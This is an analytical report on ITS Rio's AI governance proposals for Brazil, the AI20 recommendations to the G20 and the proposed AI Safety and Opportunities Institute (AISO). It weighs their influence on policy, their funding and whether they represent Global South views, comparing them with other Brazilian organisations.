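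ITS Rio mainly criticizes the institutes for focusing much more on risk than on opportunity. Their mandates concentrate on safety, and they have developed many tools for it, including benchmarks and stress tests, while governments encourage innovation mostly by providing money or cutting red tape. ITS Rio also argues that a preoccupation with threats to humanity's survival has drawn attention away from other parts of AI policy. It adds that vague talk of "safety" and "security" can turn general questions about AI into national security matters and shut down public debate about development.

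The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 supports ITS Rio's account of a shift towards opportunity, because the discussion there gave more weight to innovation, investment and infrastructure. ITS Rio also cites the British institute's change of name, but this is weaker evidence of that shift. The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security", which ITS Rio itself describes as a more explicit focus on cyber threats and misuse.

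Araujo and colleagues had anticipated a second wave that would pay more attention to innovation and might appeal to developing countries. They also defended the narrow mandate, arguing that health or education ministries can handle AI in their own fields, but that the most advanced models change so fast that governments need a small specialist body to keep up. ITS Rio uses their list of the institutes' shortcomings but does not answer this argument directly.

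### AISO's features and functions

ITS Rio proposes six features for the Brazilian institute:

- Independent governance. Neither the government nor the private sector would control AISO alone. ITS Rio's model is the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which brings several sectors together.
- Expert leadership. People would need knowledge of AI as well as a constituency to sit on the governing body. AI specialists are scarce and expensive, so sharing them would save each organisation from hiring its own.
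- An advisory role. AISO would offer evidence to governments and companies and would have no power to make or enforce rules.
- Shared methods. It would reuse, adapt and test existing evaluation methods before inventing new ones.
- National and international connections. AISO would be a "hub of hubs".
- A focus on the common good. ITS Rio sees public benefit as the interest that government and companies have in common.

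The three functions closely follow those of the first wave. The first is research, which would cover opportunities as well as safety. The second, "guided practices", means influencing developers through technical guidelines and standard protocols. The third is cooperation between sectors and with other countries.

A hub of hubs would connect organisations that already have networks of their own. Within Brazil, AISO would help universities, regulators, standards bodies and companies work directly with one another. Abroad, it would deal mainly with similar institutes. ITS Rio wants Brazil to follow global safety standards and also offer its own solutions and views.

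The hub is partly meant to avoid duplication. Inmetro, Brazil's metrology institute, already researches AI safety and has set up an AI centre. The government's AI plan also provides for a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI. ITS Rio says AISO should do only what existing bodies cannot do, alone or together, but Inmetro already does research and provides technical guidance. Of the proposed functions, coordination would fill the clearest gap.

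An advisory role for the institute fits the direction of Brazilian legislation. *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no 'existencial'* (O Globo, GDA, 2026) describes two bills in the Chamber of Deputies that would give the data protection authority the leading role in AI regulation. An institute with regulatory powers would have to compete with that authority.

ITS Rio notes that Singapore's institute aims to build expertise in local languages, but its own design for AISO includes no comparable speciality, such as testing models in Portuguese or in Brazil's Indigenous languages. AI20 had identified language as a risk a year earlier. Reusing foreign tests saves money, but a test written for English speakers may miss failures that matter in Brazil.

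### The consultations and Microsoft's funding

ITS Rio discussed the proposal at two closed meetings before publishing the English report in September 2025. In February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, it discussed a draft with more than 40 peers from the Network of Centers. The second meeting, a workshop in Brasília in March, had more than 25 Brazilian participants, two-thirds from government organisations and the rest from the private sector and academia.

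CEBRI's *Artificial Intelligence Safety & Opportunities Institute (AISO) in Brazil* had announced the workshop as a meeting of the public and private sectors, academia and civil society, but the CEBRI report's account of who attended does not mention civil society. That is a significant gap for a proposal built on multistakeholder governance, because workers, consumers and people affected by automated decisions may not share the priorities of officials and companies.

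Both meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without identifying the speaker. The report combines the results, so it is impossible to tell which ideas came from Brazilian officials and which from foreign academics. Some of the comments were these:

- AISO could have public, private or mixed funding, and could build on an existing institution such as Inmetro.
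- On safety, it should concentrate on "red lines", uses of AI that international documents rule out, such as mass surveillance and social scoring.
- It should produce technical knowledge and avoid advocacy.
- Brazil should produce technology as well as consume it.
- AISO could help with sandboxes, a possibility that the draft had not analysed.

The proposal's Global South character comes largely from its emphasis on national production. Brazil would use the institute to develop its own technology and gain influence over international standards, as well as to check foreign products.

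A one-line note in the report discloses that Microsoft partly funded it. Microsoft is also listed as a member of CEBRI, along with Google, Amazon Web Services and Huawei. The funding matters because Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from an institute that promotes adoption and cannot regulate. This doesn't show that Microsoft shaped the conclusions. The British, American and Japanese institutes also lack regulatory powers, and ITS Rio warns against capture by any single interest. But the report does not describe Microsoft's role or explain how ITS Rio protected its judgement, so readers have particular reason to examine the case for "opportunity" and the option of private funding.

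### Joining a network of government institutes

ITS Rio wants AISO to be independent of government but also aligned with the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members represent governments. It offers two models without choosing between them. An independent centre would be harder for any one interest to capture, but officials would find it difficult to take part formally. A government-run body that works closely with other sectors would avoid that problem, but would struggle to raise money outside the state.

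According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya's membership shows that a country outside the rich world can belong. An October 2024 table that ITS Rio reproduces lists no institute for Kenya or Australia, so countries evidently did not need a finished institute to join.

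Membership in the international network of AI safety institutes probably requires government backing. When the United States announced the network's first meeting, it invited experts from each member's safety institute or an "equivalent government-backed scientific office". Singapore's institute is linked to a university, and South Korea's consortium works under government supervision, so an organisation can represent its country while sitting partly outside the state. AISO could probably join if the Brazilian government named it as the national representative. Without that decision, it might attend meetings or work on joint tests, but it would be unlikely to have Brazil's seat.

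Araujo and colleagues suggested another route, a network with several levels of membership. Core members would see the most information and accept limits on their activities, while outer members would have less access and more freedom. An independent AISO would fit the outer level. But Araujo and colleagues also think government status has probably helped institutes negotiate access to companies' leading models and may have given them sensitive information from other agencies. An independent body would need agreements with companies and ministries to obtain either.

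ITS Rio's case for an independent institute remains serious. ITS Rio cites the Paris summit as evidence that a body under one authority can quickly lose its independence, and the American institute was under review after a change of president. A board drawn from several sectors could better survive an election. A government-designated institute with a mixed board and protected funding would keep some of both advantages, though ministers could still withdraw the designation.

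### Safety and opportunity in one institute

ITS Rio argues that work on AI safety and work on AI's opportunities need the same scarce experts, and that reliable evidence helps both. South Korea's AI institute offers some support for combining them. Its first director described its job as helping Korean AI companies by reducing the risks that make them less competitive. A hospital, for instance, is more likely to buy a diagnostic system that a competent body has tested on local patients.

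The objection comes from work published before the AISO report. Araujo and colleagues say the first institutes' narrow focus helped them recruit specialists, move quickly and cooperate. They also call France's decision to play down safety at the Paris summit a possible "concerning detour". Bottino's *Announcing the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025), a mailing-list message, invited partners worldwide to collaborate. The only reply in its thread congratulates ITS Rio and does not discuss the institute's design.

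The danger is greatest when the two aims compete for money or lead to different advice. An institute can demonstrate new companies and investment more easily than accidents it has prevented, so its managers may gradually favour promotion. If AISO had helped a ministry adopt a system and later found a serious fault in it, publishing the finding would also expose AISO's own mistake. Work on opportunities could also suffer, because companies may hesitate to share early plans with a body that might publicise their weaknesses.

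Following the advice to concentrate on red lines would protect a minimum of safety work, but this approach is a poor fit for many of the harms that concern Brazilians. O Globo's account of the debate in Brazil emphasises disinformation, manipulated images of minors, algorithmic discrimination and effects on jobs. Some of these harms call for tests and safeguards on lawful products, which a list of forbidden uses would not provide. ITS Rio says AISO should pursue safety and opportunity at the same time, but it does not propose separate teams or budgets for the two, or a rule for which should prevail when they conflict.

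## Evidence of influence and of whom ITS Rio speaks for

Whether governments acted on ITS Rio's proposals and in what sense those proposals represent Latin American or Global South views are separate questions. A ministry might adopt advice that came mostly from Germans, and a proposal that many Brazilians support might have no effect on policy.

### AI20 and the G20 leaders' declaration

AI20 was meant for the G20 leaders, who met in Rio in November 2024 and issued the 85-paragraph G20 Rio Leaders' Declaration. Three paragraphs form its AI section, and an earlier one on online information also covers algorithms and intellectual property. The table compares AI20's five recommendations with the closest wording in those four paragraphs.

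| AI20 recommendation | Closest wording in the declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An overview of regulatory sandboxes | A "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that limits risks | Similar aim, no mention of sandboxes |
| Treat AI for the Sustainable Development Goals as "Public Interest AI" | AI "for good and for all"; a UN role in using AI for sustainable development | Similar aim, different term |
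| Use AI to simplify and summarise state documents | Digital literacy and skills are essential to digital inclusion | No match |
| Hold a global conference on copyright and AI | Transparency about algorithms should respect intellectual property | No match |
| Agree that AI cannot be an author or hold copyright | General respect for intellectual property | No match |

The two partial matches are too general to trace to AI20, and one of the ideas is older. Mazin and colleagues cite the G20's 2023 New Delhi summit, which had already called for responsible AI in support of the development goals. They also borrowed from T20, the think tanks' forum, in suggesting that work on public information could join a future "Data20" group. In both cases, ideas from the G20's own process went into AI20.

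The leaders' most concrete steps on AI concerned subjects that AI20 did not cover. They welcomed labour ministers' decision to write guidelines for safe AI at work, and they looked forward to discussions in a high-level initiative or task force on AI under South Africa's 2025 presidency.

Still, absence from a communiqué is only weak evidence of failure. All G20 members must accept the wording, so unusual proposals rarely survive. The *São Luís Declaration* (2024), from the official forums for think tanks, civil society, trade unions and women, asked for "regulatory interoperability", meaning national AI rules that work together, but that term does not appear in the leaders' AI section either.

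### Why a match would not prove influence

Even a close match would have been hard to trace to one source, because many organisations were advising the G20. T20's recommendations alone drew on more than 300 policy briefs, according to T20 Brasil's *T20 Communiqué* (2024). The science academies' group, S20 (2024), made AI one of its five themes. G20 Brasil, the presidency's website, reports that the business group submitted proposals on responsible AI on 9 September, eleven days after ITS Rio published AI20.

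The G20's own ministers are the most likely source of much of the leaders' wording. The G20 (2024) ministerial declaration of 13 September covered AI for sustainable development and the reduction of inequalities. *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation*, an Associated Press story published by DT Next, reports that the ministers called for ethical, transparent and accountable AI with human oversight. Renata Mielli, an adviser to Brazil's science ministry, hoped that the leaders would refer to this work. The leaders' declaration also calls for transparency, accountability and human oversight.

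AI20 also seems to have lacked a formal route to the negotiators. *Transformação Digital Inclusiva* (Bioni, Pigatto et al., 2024) explains that the official groups could take their recommendations to the sherpas, who negotiate on the leaders' behalf. ITS Rio may have had an informal route through CEBRI, which sat on T20's organising committee and worked with ITS Rio on AISO the following year. No public evidence shows that AI20 reached negotiators that way.

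Others have claimed credit for the AI language. Bioni and colleagues, who helped run T20's digital task force, write that the passages on digital skills and jobs convey the demands of civil society and unions. In *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchet (2024) credits the unions' group and G20 Social, a programme of civil society events, and does not mention ITS Rio. Blanchet's strongest example is the guidelines for AI at work, because they are a specific commitment on a subject unions had pressed. To show its own influence, ITS Rio would need a similarly specific example, such as a call for a copyright conference, and preferably a draft or an official's account showing where the idea came from.

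Brazilian law does not provide one. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the country's main AI bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders. The bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies in November 2026. It goes further on this point than AI20's contributors, who thought payment "seems impossible" for now.

### What happened to the AISO proposal

There is no public evidence that Brazil had created or funded AISO by late 2026. Officials discussed the idea at the March 2025 workshop in Brasília, but ITS Rio and CEBRI organised that meeting, and there is no sign of a formal government process. Ministries may have considered the proposal since then without publishing anything.

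Meanwhile, the government has pursued some of the same work through its own bodies:

- **A national centre.** An April 2025 budget table from the Brazilian government plans R$40 million for a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI. The same AI plan allots R$9.1 billion to AI for the country's industrial policy.
- **Inmetro.** Inmetro's *Artificial Intelligence Center* states that industry will guide the strategic objectives of the metrology institute's AI centre, whereas ITS Rio wanted several sectors to share control of AISO.
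- **A presidential bill.** The president sent Congress a bill in December 2025 that would let federal bodies support infrastructure for evaluating AI safety and transparency, according to IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), from the Brazilian bar institute.

The national centre's progress is unclear. *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025), from the science ministry (MCTI), reports that 25 of the AI plan's 54 actions had delivered results by November 2025 and another 15 had begun. The centre could be among these 40 or the remaining 14. Larger sums have gone to computing. Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* reports that a R$2.2 billion package in August 2026 included a supercomputer, a national cloud and a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek.

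The presidential bill comes closest to ITS Rio's thinking. The article that would allow support for safety evaluation also encourages innovation and Brazil's technological autonomy, and the president proposed it three months after ITS Rio published the English report on AISO. The timing suggests possible influence, but the government's AI plan had already combined industrial projects with a centre for trustworthy AI. The article would also permit spending but not require it, and supporting test infrastructure is a much smaller step than founding an independent institute.

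According to CEBRI's edition of the proposal, AISO should fit alongside the national AI regulation system in the bill that the Senate passed in December 2024. The exact form of that system will be uncertain until the Chamber votes, which gives the government a reason to wait.

Brazil has also taken part in international AI safety work without such an institute. It co-chaired a security working group with Japan for the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI Governance*. This weakens the argument that Brazil needs AISO to join these discussions, but it doesn't remove the need for technical expertise, because a country can chair a working group without being able to test an advanced model.

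### New Delhi and the United Nations

No public evidence shows that ITS Rio took part in the New Delhi summit or in two new United Nations bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It may still have done so, because complete lists of participants are hard to find and a researcher could have attended without the institute announcing it.

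Brazil's government sent a large delegation to the summit in New Delhi, and Data Privacy Brasil, a digital-rights organisation, planned to take part in both the summit and the Global Dialogue. By contrast, ITS Rio's best-documented international AI event of 2026 was the HEMISPHERES forum, which it hosted in Brazil.

### Who wrote the proposals

AI20 names 20 contributors but doesn't give their nationalities or employers. ITS Rio's web page for the report describes the experts only as coming from various fields and nationalities. The number from Latin American countries other than Brazil is therefore unknown.

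Two of its three chapters list a contact address, Wolfgang Schulz's at HIIG in Berlin for the sandbox chapter and Florian Martin-Bariteau's at the University of Ottawa for the copyright chapter. A contact is not necessarily the main author, but northern academics probably had a leading part in both chapters.

The range of examples is also narrow, since the sandboxes and public-information projects are all in Brazil, France or Poland. Colombia could have been another Latin American example, as the later HEMISPHERES policy brief discusses sandboxes there.

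AISO is more clearly a Brazilian project. CEBRI says it worked with ITS Rio so that "Brazil and the Global South" could respond creatively to technology. Yet the institutes they examined in detail are in Europe, North America and Asia, and they report no consultation with other Latin American countries apart from the Network of Centers session in Paris. They could have asked those countries about sharing an institute, which would have spread the cost of scarce experts.

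### Northern money, control and access

Much of the money for this work came from the North: from German, Norwegian and EU public funds, and from Microsoft.

The case against these arrangements is that funders can shape an agenda before anyone starts writing. They decide which subjects to support, northern partners often lead the application, and an institute that needs another grant learns which ideas attract money. AI20 partly fits this account. It devotes a chapter to sandboxes and treats the EU's AI Act as a useful legal model, but it has no chapter on jobs or shared AI infrastructure, which other groups raised with the G20 that year.

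Comparing the two reports adds a little to the suspicion. The publicly funded AI20 proposes making AI providers liable when their tools infringe copyright. The report that Microsoft helped fund stresses adoption and proposes an institute with no power over companies. But the reports cover different subjects, and there is no public evidence that a funder changed either one.

However, ITS Rio would probably have had a smaller audience without its northern partners. German support helped it hold a public conference in the G20's host country, and the Network of Centers let it discuss the AISO draft with foreign peers. Other Brazilian organisations also rely on such ties. The Igarapé Institute, a security think tank, wrote its advice to the G20 with the American think tank New America. Data Privacy Brasil has held workshops as part of a consortium supported by Internews, an American media non-profit.

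Celso Amorim, President Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, made a political argument for working with Europeans in June 2026, at a forum that CEBRI runs with a German foundation and the EU's delegation in Brazil. The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* reports that he called the two regions natural allies on AI regulation and ethics because neither leads the race. If Amorim is right, a German institute may share ITS Rio's interest in limiting dependence on American and Chinese companies. Microsoft's interests are different, so it makes little sense to treat all northern funding alike.

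Partners can create opportunities for ITS Rio and also influence the agenda. To judge the balance between the two, an outsider would need to know who chose AI20's three subjects and whether ITS Rio ever rejected a partner's idea. ITS Rio and its partners have not published that information.

Data Privacy Brasil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting* recommends keeping this kind of record, drawing on NetMundial+10, a 2024 multistakeholder meeting on digital policy that asked organisers to document how they handled contributions and disagreements. The AISO report only partly meets that standard because it summarises the comments from both consultations but does not identify which ones changed the proposal.

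### Data Privacy Brasil and the Igarapé Institute

Other Brazilian organisations have taken different messages to similar forums. T20 published a brief by the Igarapé Institute on the gap between countries that shape AI governance and countries that do not. The institute's *New Brief Urges G20 to Bridge the Growing AI Governance Divide* summarises the brief's three requests, which appear in the table.

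| | ITS Rio | Igarapé Institute | Data Privacy Brasil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | AI institutes focus on risk and neglect opportunity | Most AI rules come from the North and may not suit the South | Southern groups attend summits without setting the agenda |
| Main requests | A Brazilian AI institute; G20 action on public-interest AI and copyright | A G20 statement of goals, talks among digital ministers, and a forum for sharing AI infrastructure | Early open consultation, a record of dissent, and proof of how contributions were used |
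| Who would gain most influence | Experts from several sectors | Governments of developing countries | Civil society and affected communities |

All three cooperate with northern organisations and want the South to have more say. ITS Rio and Data Privacy Brasil also agree that "AI safety" is too vague a term. Data Privacy Brasil wants to know whether the term covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents, because the answer affects who is responsible for preventing harm.

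They differ most over opportunity. According to CEBRI, participants in the AISO consultations saw new AI institutes dividing into two camps, one focused on national security, as in Britain, and the other on opportunities and national development, as in France and India. The participants suggested that Brazil could combine the two.

The New Delhi summit left Data Privacy Brasil disappointed with India's approach. Industrial policy and partnerships with large technology companies dominated the event, where Google promoted a $15 billion investment in AI infrastructure and Microsoft promoted one of $17.5 billion. Civil society had no formal way to influence the final declaration, which contained no binding commitments. Data Privacy Brasil accepts that countries want to develop AI but argues that human rights need priority too. The AISO proposal offers little protection against the same imbalance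 because it has no rule for resolving conflicts between safety and opportunity.

The Igarapé Institute's approach relies more on governments. Its themes are closer to the Rio declaration than AI20's are. In that declaration, G20 leaders recognised the need to include developing countries' voices and called for help in building their capacity. But the declaration's AI section did not create the forum that the brief requested, and similar themes are no better proof of influence for Igarapé than they would be for ITS Rio.

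Giving southern governments more seats would also leave some of Data Privacy Brasil's complaints unresolved. In recent processes, civil society groups have had limited access to preparatory documents and little time to respond. Some feared that public criticism would hurt their visa applications, according to Data Privacy Brasil. A government delegation can represent a developing country while its citizens still face all of these obstacles.

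All three organisations are Brazilian, so even their agreement would not establish a Latin American position. Mexico and Argentina also belong to the G20, and groups there may have other priorities. Data Privacy Brasil has a wider base through the Global South Alliance, which has grown to 26 organisations, but these are still a small part of the region's civil society.

Southern governments disagree as well. Data Privacy Brasil recounts that in New Delhi, Lula warned about autonomous weapons and disinformation and wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, while India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, hoped AI would "supercharge" economic growth. An institute that wanted to speak for the Global South would have to choose which of these positions to represent.
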